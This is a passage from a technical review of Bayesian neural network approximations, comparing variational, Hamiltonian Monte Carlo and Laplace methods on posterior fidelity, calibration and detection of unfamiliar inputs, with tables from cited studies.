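As a remedy, Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, matches the gradient of log q to the gradient of the log-posterior instead of minimising the reverse KL divergence. The method works with small batches of data and with networks as large as vision transformers. Its proof of convergence assumes that the family is rich enough to represent certain mixtures of these gradients. Kim concedes that this is a strong assumption but notes that it holds if the posterior and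 the family are both Gaussian, which excludes posteriors with several peaks. The method also compares gradients only at weights drawn from the current approximation, so a distant peak has almost no influence on the fit. Kim points out that the reverse KL divergence is bad at detecting collapse, but the experiments on real data use the evidence lower bound as their measure, which ranks fits to the same posterior exactly as that divergence does. These experiments can show that the method optimises well, but not that it finds peaks that other methods miss.

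### Recent optimisers and the tails of the predictions

Most of these experiments used small networks. At larger scale, the best-known recent method is IVON, an optimiser that fits mean-field Gaussians, which Shen and colleagues introduced in *Variational learning is effective for large deep networks* (2024). Even if IVON is effective, the fitted Gaussian may not resemble the posterior, because good test predictions don't require it to. Many variational algorithms for deep learning also give the likelihood extra weight relative to the KL penalty, as Odgers and colleagues point out. Coker and colleagues suggest that this rescaling may undo the excessive regularisation that their theorem describes. When it does, predictions improve because the objective has changed, and the mean-field approximation to the stated posterior is no better than before.

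Odgers and colleagues used IVON for the only network experiment in their paper. They trained two networks, each with two layers, on points from a sine curve. One network was 16 units wide and the other 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the wider network had much wider uncertainty bands where there were data, as the linear theory predicts. This result is only suggestive, because they did not compare either network with its exact posterior, whose uncertainty may also have changed with the width. Variational inference has also not become the standard for predictive uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still treat ensembles of separately trained networks as the gold standard.

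Some reported failures of variational networks may come from a second Gaussian approximation, applied to the outputs. The output of a nonlinear network is generally not Gaussian, even if every weight is, but methods that avoid random sampling often compute only the output's mean and variance and assume a Gaussian shape. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge et al., 2026) computes the whole output distribution of one layer of ReLUs with random weights, using the distribution's characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of its density. For independent units these functions multiply, and a further transform accounts for the ReLU.

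Thompson and colleagues applied the exact calculation and the Gaussian shortcuts to the same trained networks on a dataset of building energy use, so any difference came from the output approximation alone. With 128 units, the total variation distance between one common shortcut and a large random sample averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and reached 0.064 at the worst one. The errors were largest where data were scarce. When the researchers removed the middle of a sine curve from the training data, all the methods agreed near the remaining points, but the Gaussian shortcuts underestimated the uncertainty in the gap.

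The exact calculation also improved results on larger tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, training with it gave a calibration error about 35% lower than the next best method. On insurance claims, it captured the risk of very large claims, which the other methods underestimated. The calculation is exact only for a single random layer, and that layer's weights can still have independent Gaussian distributions. If those distributions are too narrow in the directions that affect predictions between clusters, the predictions there will be overconfident even though the calculation is exact.

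## Comparisons with long Monte Carlo runs

No formula gives the exact posterior of a realistic network. The closest substitute is a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weights from the posterior without assuming a particular shape for it. Researchers have used such runs to measure how far Gaussian approximations are from the posterior and to test whether the posterior itself predicts well.

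### Sampling by simulated motion

HMC treats the weights θ as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape of height L(θ), the negative log-posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum m, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and simulates its motion in many small steps of size Δ:

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇L(θ), then θ ← θ + Δm, then m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇L(θ)

The algorithm then accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E at start − E at end)), where E = L(θ) + ½|m|² is the total energy. Otherwise it keeps the old weights.

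Frictionless motion conserves energy, so E changes only because the simulation takes finite steps, and the acceptance rule corrects exactly for that error. If an iteration starts from a posterior draw, it therefore ends at one too, and under mild conditions a chain of iterations converges to the posterior from any starting point. The slope of L turns the particle back whenever it climbs the side of a valley. A chain can therefore follow a curve such as w₁w₂ = 1, whereas the Laplace Gaussian extends along the tangent and away from the curve.

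A Monte Carlo chain is guaranteed to converge only in the limit of an infinitely long run, and a chain that has stayed in one region gives no evidence of others. In the two-weight network of the first section, any path between the two peaks must pass through a point where w₁w₂ = 0. L is at least 5 there, against 0.01 at the peaks, so the density at the easiest crossing is about 0.7% of its peak value, and a chain would cross now and then. With a hundred times as much data, the factor would be about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and no practical run would cross. This would not harm the predictions, because both valleys of L contain the same functions, but in a larger network nobody knows in advance whether the unvisited regions do.

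### A classifier with two parameters

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2021) compares the Laplace Gaussian with 100,000 HMC samples for a classifier small enough to plot. Its output is f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b), and a positive output means class 1 is more likely. The training labels are 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, but the data do not show exactly where the step occurs, so both parameters are uncertain.

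In the HMC samples, b is spread symmetrically, while the slope w is skewed and always positive. Once the slope is steep enough to separate the classes, increasing it leaves the fit about equally good, but decreasing it soon makes the fit worse. A negative slope reverses the predicted classes. Changing the signs of both w and b raises the loss by 5 tanh|wx + b| on every correctly classified example, so with ten confidently classified examples it reduces the likelihood by a factor of almost e⁵⁰.

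The Laplace Gaussian has the same peak as the true posterior but is symmetric. It extends as far towards negative slopes as towards steep positive ones, and classifiers sampled from the negative side give the wrong answer at the training points. Including their predictions in the average causes the underfitting. When the classifier was linearised, predictions using the same Gaussian stayed close to those of HMC.

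Immer and colleagues attribute the underfitting to using the Gaussian with the original, nonlinear model, not to the Gaussian itself. But the Gaussian in their example is also a poor approximation to the posterior, because it puts probability on slopes that the posterior practically rules out. The example also shows that underfitting doesn't require the rescaling symmetries discussed earlier. No continuous change of w and b leaves this classifier's function the same, and skewness alone is enough to cause underfitting.

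### HMC on a residual network

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on practical network designs, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections. For IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, they combined convolutional layers with an LSTM, which reads text in sequence. They left out data augmentation, which trains on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch.

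Izmailov and colleagues used a Gaussian argument to choose the length of each simulated path. If L were quadratic, as for a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, the particle would oscillate with period 2πs. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its initial momentum, so it would be an independent draw. They used the prior's standard deviation for s. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of Δ = 10⁻⁵, each sample from the ResNet-20 took 70,248 steps and about an hour, and each step required a gradient over all 40,960 training images. Three chains gave 720 samples after the first 50 from each were discarded, and required over 60 million passes through the data. Training fifty separate networks took 25,000 passes.

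For most weights, the standard deviation across the HMC samples was close to the prior's, so the posterior is about as wide in most weights as the Laplace Gaussian is along flat directions. Yet the averaged HMC predictions were correct on about 90% of test images, compared with 83% for a single trained network. This agrees with the two-weight example, where the Gaussian's main error was the direction of its spread.

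Izmailov and colleagues also plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from one chain, and the samples lay on three apparently separate islands of high density. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so they infer that the islands belong to one connected, curved region that the plane cuts in several places. In the two-weight network, for example, the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie in the same valley, but the network halfway between them outputs 1.56 instead of 1. A Gaussian's density at the midpoint is at least as high as the lower of its densities at the two ends, so a Gaussian that covers both points also covers the bad networks between them.

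Individual HMC samples can be poor even when their average is good. In a linear regression with K weights, L at a draw from the exact posterior exceeds its minimum by K/2 on average. In *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024), one random HMC sample of a network with two hidden layers of 16 tanh units had a test error of 1.08 on a protein dataset, worse than the 0.86 of a linear regression. Averaging over all samples from chains that had beaten the linear regression gave an error of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary trained network. One bad network drawn from a Gaussian approximation is therefore weak evidence against the approximation, much weaker than a bad average over many draws.

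### Distances from the HMC predictions

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures, agreement and total variation, to compare HMC with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The table includes stochastic-gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data and omits the acceptance step, and a deep ensemble, which averages 50 separately trained networks. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

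| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, best version | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |

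The mean-field Gaussian is closer to HMC than a single network is, but not as close as the deep ensemble, which many researchers don't consider Bayesian. The comparison did not include the Laplace approximation.

Closeness to HMC is also different from calibration. On CIFAR-10, HMC's confidence was lower than its accuracy. The mean-field Gaussian was more confident than HMC, and it and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated. Linear theory would have predicted that the mean-field Gaussian would be less confident than HMC, because mean-field predictions in linear models are on average too uncertain on inputs like the training data. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a real network's posterior contains a wider range of functions than a Gaussian around one solution can represent.

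The results on corrupted images are more surprising, because HMC did no better than a single network. Lowering the temperature of the posterior closed a similar gap in a small network trained on MNIST digits and tested with added noise. A likely explanation is that training images vary very little in some combinations of pixels. The data then hardly constrain the corresponding weights, so they keep the prior's spread, and noise in the test images makes them affect the predictions. If so, an approximation that is too narrow could predict better on such images than the exact posterior.

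### Whether the chains had converged

To test convergence, Izmailov and colleagues used a statistic called R̂, which compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were in different parts of weight space. This need not affect the predictions, since chains with the same hidden units in different orders would differ in individual weights but produce the same outputs.

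In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) examined the published samples and concluded that the chains do not faithfully represent the posterior's predictions. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% under some corruptions. Their accuracies also differed by up to 8 percentage points on certain corruptions. To test whether the limited number of samples could explain the disagreement, the researchers resampled the first chain with replacement. The resampled versions agreed on more than 94% of images in every case.

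Resampling treats successive samples as independent, so it understates the error of a chain that moves slowly. The three chains might therefore occupy separate regions or be exploring one region too slowly. Either way, they had not converged for predictions on corrupted images, so HMC can't serve as an exact reference for those predictions.

The evidence on ordinary test images is stronger. The total variation between the mean-field Gaussian and HMC is nearly twice that between the HMC chains, and this distance hardly changed across repeated runs. The smaller gap between the mean-field Gaussian and the deep ensemble is less certain, because chains that missed part of the posterior could bias the comparison towards one method. The argument about the curved region doesn't depend on full convergence, since any regions the chains missed would only add to what a Gaussian has to cover.

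HMC's weakness on corrupted images is probably real too. The 8-point differences between runs occurred on particular corruptions at the highest intensity. Averaged over all corruptions and intensities, HMC's accuracy varied by about one point between runs, and the deep ensemble was six points more accurate than HMC.

### The cold posterior effect

A more accurate approximation improves predictions only if the posterior itself predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found that it often does not in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They used a stochastic-gradient sampler to draw networks from cold posteriors, which have temperatures T below 1. Cooling is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times and multiplying the prior's variance by T. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and negative log-likelihood were clearly better at temperatures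 below 1/10 than at T = 1. At T = 1, the sampled networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

They tested several possible causes. The sampler passed their accuracy checks and agreed closely with HMC in networks with ten units per layer. T = 1 was best in those small networks, as it should be when the data come from the model and the prior, but larger networks needed lower temperatures. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect in the large networks. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it typically predicted the same few classes for almost every image, but no prior variance they tried removed the effect.

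Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code again and identified data augmentation as the main cause on CIFAR-10. They tested both batch normalisation and the replacement that they had used with HMC:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmented data | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Replacement, augmented data | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
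| Replacement, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Lowering the posterior temperature below T = 1 helps only with augmented data. With augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each image, but the likelihood still counts each image once. If the extra versions carry some information, the posterior at T = 1 gives the data too little weight, and a lower temperature partly corrects this.

This explanation can't apply to IMDB, where Wenzel and colleagues used no augmentation. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy on IMDB at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. With HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. They suspect that the stochastic-gradient sampler spreads its samples too widely, because it adds noise from small batches and has no acceptance step. The choice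 of prior made little difference in their runs. Accuracy on IMDB was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior.

Later work attributes the cold posterior effect to more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that each of the three factors in its title can produce the effect on its own. Curation means leaving ambiguous examples out of a dataset, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. Arbel and colleagues report that heavy-tailed priors reduce it, that accounting for augmentation doesn't remove it entirely in some models, and that researchers still have no complete explanation. Outside classification, *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors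 also improved results in deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to play games from rewards. Curation can't be responsible there, because the data come from the agent's own play.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. It also argues that a posterior with T below 1 is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood. In regression, raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/T amounts to multiplying the assumed noise variance by T. In classification, the powers of the class probabilities no longer sum to 1. The factor that restores the sum depends on the weights and the training inputs, so it must go into the prior. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier claim that a simple change of likelihood is enough.

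The cold posterior effect is therefore not evidence against Gaussian approximations. Wenzel and colleagues found it with a sampler that does not assume a Gaussian posterior, and the best-supported explanations concern the likelihood, with the prior as a possible second cause. But the effect makes experiments with Gaussians harder to interpret. Cooling a Laplace Gaussian brings its samples closer to the MAP estimate. If this improves predictions, the Gaussian may have been too wide, or the exact posterior may have needed cooling as well. Cooling can also correct a mean-field Gaussian when the exact posterior needs no correction, as Odgers and colleagues showed in linear models. Comparing the Gaussian with HMC, without data augmentation, largely avoids this ambiguity.

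### Separate peaks and the order of hidden units

The peaks that a Gaussian misses affect its predictions only if they represent different functions. The number of such peaks is hard to measure because a chain can fail to reach even one good region. Sommer and colleagues ran up to 12 chains per experiment on small regression datasets, using fully connected networks with up to seven layers and 64 units per layer. HMC with fixed settings beat a linear regression in only 1% of experiments. A version that adjusts its step size and path length automatically did much better with tanh units, though less reliably as the networks grew. With ReLUs, many chains got stuck near their starting point almost immediately. Differences between chains can therefore reflect bad starting points as well as separate peaks.

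Sommer and colleagues also plotted pairs of weights from ten chains in a seven-layer network. The regions the chains occupied were more connected in deeper layers than in early ones. This is only suggestive, because chains that overlap in a plot of two weights can still be far apart in other weights.

Reordering the hidden units explains a large part of the separation, at least in a network with one hidden layer. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) drew 1,000 HMC samples from a network with 512 hidden units trained on MNIST digits. They fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight, using its mean and variance across the samples. They then repeated the fit after reordering each sample's hidden units to match a reference sample as closely as possible.

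| Source of the predictions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| HMC samples | 98.4% |
| Gaussian fitted to the HMC samples | 11.1% |
| Gaussian fitted after reordering | 82.3% |
| Mean-field variational Gaussian | 98.1% |

Before reordering, the fitted Gaussian classifies the ten digits hardly better than guessing, although it matches the samples' mean and variance for every weight. Reordering recovers most of the accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suspect that imperfect matching causes some of the remaining loss, but the fitted Gaussian also leaves out all dependence between weights.

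The variational Gaussian also has independent weights, but it predicts almost as well as HMC because it is fitted differently. Matching the means and variances of the samples minimises the KL divergence from the posterior to the Gaussian, which favours covering everything the samples cover. Variational inference minimises the reverse divergence, so it avoids weights that fit the data badly. In this network, neither Gaussian both matches the spread of the weights and predicts well.

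Other studies account for the symmetry when approximating the posterior. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) averages a variational distribution over all orderings of the hidden units, and proves that the average fits the posterior better. Averaging a given distribution this way can't change its predictions, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function a network computes. Predictions can improve only if training under the new objective finds a different distribution. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) fixes some weights as constants so that only one ordering remains, and reports much better results from existing approximation methods. Fixing weights also leaves fewer to approximate, so removing duplicate peaks may not explain the whole improvement.

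Xiao and colleagues build on a conjecture that the loss has essentially one basin once the networks' hidden units are reordered to match. This may not fully describe larger networks. The ResNet-20 chains disagreed on many corrupted images, and different orderings can't explain this because reordering the units doesn't change a network's predictions. The posterior may contain separate regions with different functions, or one region so large that each chain covered only part of it. Three chains of 240 samples are too few to tell which.

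## Prediction tests of the Laplace approximation

The large comparisons with HMC left out the Laplace approximation, so most evidence about how well it predicts comes from ordinary test sets. Researchers draw weights from the Laplace Gaussian, average the outputs of the resulting networks, and compare the averages with the correct answers.

Predicting by running networks with weights sampled from the Laplace approximation is newer than the approximation. MacKay computed his 1992 error bars from a linear expansion of the network around the MAP weights. Neil Lawrence left out the linear expansion in his 2001 thesis, *Variational Inference in Probabilistic Models*. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, reports that the resulting predictions were so poor that they gave low probability even to the training targets. Ritter, Botev and Barber met the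 same problem in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (2018) and reduced it with extra settings that narrow the Gaussian. The other remedy is to return to the linear expansion.

### Accuracy and calibration of sampled networks

Roy and colleagues compared sampled and linearised Laplace using the same Gaussian and prior precision. They trained a convolutional network with 44,000 weights on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network with 270,000 weights. All three datasets have ten classes.

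| Dataset | Prediction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Negative log-likelihood | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sampled | 14.6% | 58.9% | 3.81 | 0.443 |
| MNIST | Linearised | 92.6% | 96.8% | 0.31 | 0.251 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Sampled | 9.8% | 61.8% | 4.51 | 0.518 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linearised | 86.2% | 89.7% | 0.42 | 0.147 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampled | 71.7% | 84.3% | 1.00 | 0.221 |
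| CIFAR-10 | Linearised | 86.3% | 95.1% | 0.61 | 0.337 |

A classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a negative log-likelihood of 2.30. Sampled Laplace does much worse than that on the first two datasets because its predictions are wrong and fairly confident. The CIFAR-10 result looks less severe, but Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision there to get meaningful samples.

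On CIFAR-10, sampled Laplace has the lower reported ECE, but this is probably not a real advantage. In any bin of predictions, the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the sum of their distances from 1. For linearised Laplace on CIFAR-10, these distances average 0.049 and 0.137, so its ECE can't be above 0.186 by the usual definition, yet the reported value is 0.337. The MNIST value of 0.251 is impossible for the same reason. The calculation may have given every bin equal weight, however few predictions it contained. By the usual definition, the ECE on CIFAR-10 must lie between 0.088 and 0.186 for linearised Laplace and between 0.126 and 0.44 for sampled Laplace, so linearised Laplace could have the lower ECE. Linearised Laplace has a clearly better negative log-likelihood.

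Sampled Laplace was also poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For the networks trained on digits and clothing, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than chance, while linearised Laplace scored between 0.60 and 0.79. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on photographs of house numbers, sampled Laplace scored 0.60 and linearised Laplace scored 0.85.

Immer and colleagues had found a similar loss of accuracy with Kronecker-factored curvature and convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the MAP network classified 80.9% of test images correctly, sampled Laplace 21.7% and linearised Laplace 81.4%. They chose the prior precision separately for each method on validation data, so a poor choice doesn't explain the 21.7%.

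The errors in confidence differed from those in Roy and colleagues' results. On CIFAR-10, the sampled predictions had a negative log-likelihood of 2.11, so they were low in confidence rather than confidently wrong. Their ECE was only 0.095, hardly worse than the 0.084 of linearised Laplace, because a classifier that is right a fifth of the time is well calibrated if its confidence is also about 20%. On Fashion-MNIST, sampled Laplace was right on 84.4% of images with an ECE of 0.411, and at that accuracy most of the gap between confidence and accuracy must be underconfidence. The number of networks averaged may explain the difference from Roy and colleagues' results, since confident networks that disagree give a low-confidence average only if there are enough of them.

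In the same Fashion-MNIST experiment, the detection score is a poor guide to the other measures of prediction. Immer and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.945 for sampled Laplace and 0.864 for the MAP network on this dataset, although they write that the sampled networks were consistently the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Raising the prior precision after training

Along an eigenvector of the GGN with eigenvalue λ, the Laplace Gaussian has variance 1/(λ + α). The usual fix for sampled Laplace is to keep the trained weights and raise α. Going from α = 1 to α = 1,000 divides the variance by 1,000 where λ is 0, by 92 where λ is 10, and by only 2 where λ is 1,000. Raising α therefore mainly reduces the variance along the flat directions, which cause most of the misfit when the original network uses the sampled weights.

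Those directions also account for most of the legitimate uncertainty, because some of them affect the output at new inputs. Roy and colleagues say a high prior precision is known to shrink predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

As α increases, the misfit on the training data shrinks faster than the useful uncertainty at new inputs. In the second-order expansion, a step in the kernel changes a training output by an amount proportional to 1/α. At a new input, the same step can change the output through first derivatives, and the resulting standard deviation is proportional to 1/√α. Multiplying α by 100 therefore divides the misfit by about 100 but the useful uncertainty by only 10. For some range of α, the sampled networks can then fit the data and still disagree elsewhere. In a large network with a severe misfit, α may have to be so large that little disagreement remains.

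Changing the prior precision α after training breaks the link with Bayes' theorem, as damping does. The two-weight network had α = 0.01. Raising α to 100 in the GGN-based Gaussian gives sampled outputs with a mean of 0.998 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The fit improves from terrible to excellent, but the Gaussian is now overconfident, since the exact posterior under the original prior has a standard deviation of 0.32. The Gaussian doesn't approximate the posterior for α = 100 either, because for any α above 10 the posterior peaks where both weights are zero and the network outputs 0. Immer and colleagues object to adjusting the prior after training because the trained weights are then no longer a MAP estimate. In their comparisons on small datasets, they retrained the network for each prior precision and report that linearised Laplace beat sampled Laplace at every value.

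Tuning after training can still give good results by the usual measures. Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, started from a residual network with 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ECE of 4.57%. They averaged 30 networks drawn from a diagonal Laplace Gaussian and tuned α and N, the number of examples that multiplies the average curvature. They chose the settings by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. The best settings gave 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.18%.

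The improvement in ECE is probably somewhat overstated, because Humt and colleagues appear to have measured it on the images they used for tuning. It also required little uncertainty about the weights, since the average confidence only had to fall by a few percentage points. The comparison left out unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty remained on them. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they tuned on one half of the validation images and tested on the other. Calibration and accuracy improved there too, with ECE starting at 2.63%.

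Ritter and colleagues narrowed the Gaussian in a less obvious way. In a Kronecker-factored block, each eigenvalue is a product qw of one eigenvalue from each factor, so the precision with the prior included should be qw + α. They used instead

(q + √α)(w + √α) = qw + √α(q + w) + α

This keeps the matrix easy to invert, but the middle term can be very large. If q is 10,000, w is 0 and α is 1, the precision rises from 1 to 10,001, and the variance of a flat direction falls from 1 to 0.0001. In Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, this change alone raised sampled Laplace's accuracy from 21.7% to 80.8%. It didn't help reliably with fully connected networks. Immer and colleagues also showed that the approximation is unnecessary, because the eigenvectors of the two factors are enough to invert the correct precision with almost no extra storage.

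Practitioners choose α either by its effect on validation data or by maximising the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood. Daxberger and colleagues consider the marginal likelihood more principled because it needs no validation data. But as the two-weight ReLU network showed, a good estimate of the marginal likelihood doesn't guarantee that sampled networks fit the data. Antorán Cabiscol remarks in a footnote that even for linearised Laplace, tuning α by the standard estimate will most likely not improve calibration. The thesis attributes this to stochastic optimisation, early stopping and normalisation layers, which are all common in modern training.

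### Detection of unfamiliar inputs without the Hessian

If α has so much influence, the fitted curvature might contribute little. Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov (2024) tested this in *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation* by deleting the Hessian from the precision matrix, leaving only αI. They trained an 18-layer residual network on three image datasets and applied the Laplace approximation only to its last layer, where sampled and linearised predictions coincide. The table gives AUROC in percent for unfamiliar images that resemble the training set (near) and ones that don't (far). The empirical Fisher, an alternative to the GGN, is built from the gradients of the training loss. The first row uses only the MAP network's highest class probability, without a Gaussian.

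| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| GGN | 88.94 | 91.54 | 81.44 | 80.00 | 81.84 | 89.39 |
| Kronecker-factored | 88.02 | 90.73 | 80.30 | 77.77 | 81.73 | 88.94 |
| Empirical Fisher | 89.54 | 92.09 | 81.66 | 80.17 | 81.86 | 89.45 |
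| Prior precision only | 90.01 | 92.50 | 81.45 | 80.79 | 81.88 | 89.45 |

The version without a Hessian beats the GGN in all six tests and matches or beats every fitted version in five. Calibration on ordinary test images hardly changed. Many of the margins are no larger than the variation between the three training runs, so the claim that the Hessian harms detection is weakly supported. The results do support the weaker claim that the Hessian didn't help.

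The detection scores obtained without the Hessian are hard to reconcile with the Bayesian interpretation. The variance of an output is then the squared length of the last layer's input vector divided by α. This variance contains no information about which directions the training data covered, so the scores can't come from a posterior that is narrow where data were plentiful. On ImageNet-200, the MAP network's confidence gave better detection scores than every version of the Gaussian. On the two CIFAR datasets, the Kronecker-factored version matched the MAP confidence to within 0.03 points, which suggests that the tuned Gaussian added almost no uncertainty.

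Zhdanov and colleagues also say they chose α by marginal likelihood for every method, which is puzzling. If all the curvatures are zero, the Laplace estimate reduces to the fit minus (α/2)|θ*|², which keeps improving as α falls to zero and the variance grows without limit. They don't explain how they avoided this. The Hessian may still have affected the results through the choice of α.

### The posterior of the linearised network

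Linearised Laplace changes the network instead of the Gaussian. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at x with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ*. The linearised network is

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

The linearised network is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. At θ*, a MAP estimate of the original network, it has the same outputs and first derivatives as the original, so the gradient of its loss is also zero there. Because the linearised network is linear in the weights, the Hessian of its loss is exactly the GGN plus αI. The loss is therefore convex, and θ* is its global minimum.

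In regression with Gaussian noise, this loss is also exactly quadratic. The Gaussian with mean θ* and precision GGN + αI is then the exact posterior of the linearised network, though only an approximation for the original one. Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions from this Gaussian should use the linearised network. The output at x is then Gaussian, with

mean f(x, θ*) and covariance J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

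In the two-weight network with α = 0.01, the flat direction (1, −1) has no first-order effect on the output, so its variance of 100 does not affect the linearised prediction. At the training input, this prediction has a mean of 0.999 and a standard deviation of 0.316. The exact posterior gives 0.98 and 0.32, while networks sampled from the same Laplace approximation give a mean of −49.

Classification needs one more step, which averages the class probability over the Gaussian output. With two classes, a mean output m with variance s² gives approximately

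p = sigmoid( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the MAP network's output is m = 4, its confidence is 0.98, and an output variance of 10 reduces this to 0.86. The correction never changes the output's sign, so with two classes linearised Laplace always predicts the same class as the MAP network. Its good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the Gaussian resembles the posterior. With more classes the predicted class can change, and Roy and colleagues report 92.6% accuracy on MNIST for linearised Laplace, well below the 98.7% for their diffusion method.

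A linear model with Gaussian weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Before the data, the linearised network's outputs at x and x′ have covariance

k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ / α

After the data, for a single output, the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + Λ⁻¹]⁻¹ k(X, x)

X denotes the N training inputs, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs. For the two-weight network at x = 1, with a prior variance of 199.8 and Λ⁻¹ of 0.1, the formula gives 0.09995, the square of the 0.316 found above. The matrix to invert has one row per training example rather than one per weight. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues used this formula with 3,200 of the training images, keeping the correlations between weights. The ECE was 0.017, compared with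 0.066 for the MAP network and 0.084 for linearised Laplace with Kronecker factors.

Immer and colleagues justify linearising the network as a matter of consistency, because the GGN is the Hessian of the linearised network's loss. Using the GGN with the original network can't fully explain underfitting, though, because in their two-parameter classifier the Gaussian based on the original network's exact Hessian also underfitted when they sampled networks from it.

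### Small datasets

Immer and colleagues compared the methods on eight small classification datasets, using fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 tanh units. They repeated each comparison on ten random splits and chose the prior precision using validation data. The table gives test negative log-likelihoods for one hidden layer on five of the datasets. The last column gives results for a method that keeps the linearised network but refits the Gaussian's mean and covariance by variational inference.

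| Dataset | Examples | MAP | Sampled | Linearised | Linearised, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of glass | 214 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Ionosphere radar | 351 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Vehicle outlines | 846 | 0.433 | 0.795 | 0.451 | 0.396 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,797 | 0.086 | 0.671 | 0.256 | 0.170 |
| Satellite images | 6,435 | 0.222 | 0.429 | 0.240 | 0.219 |

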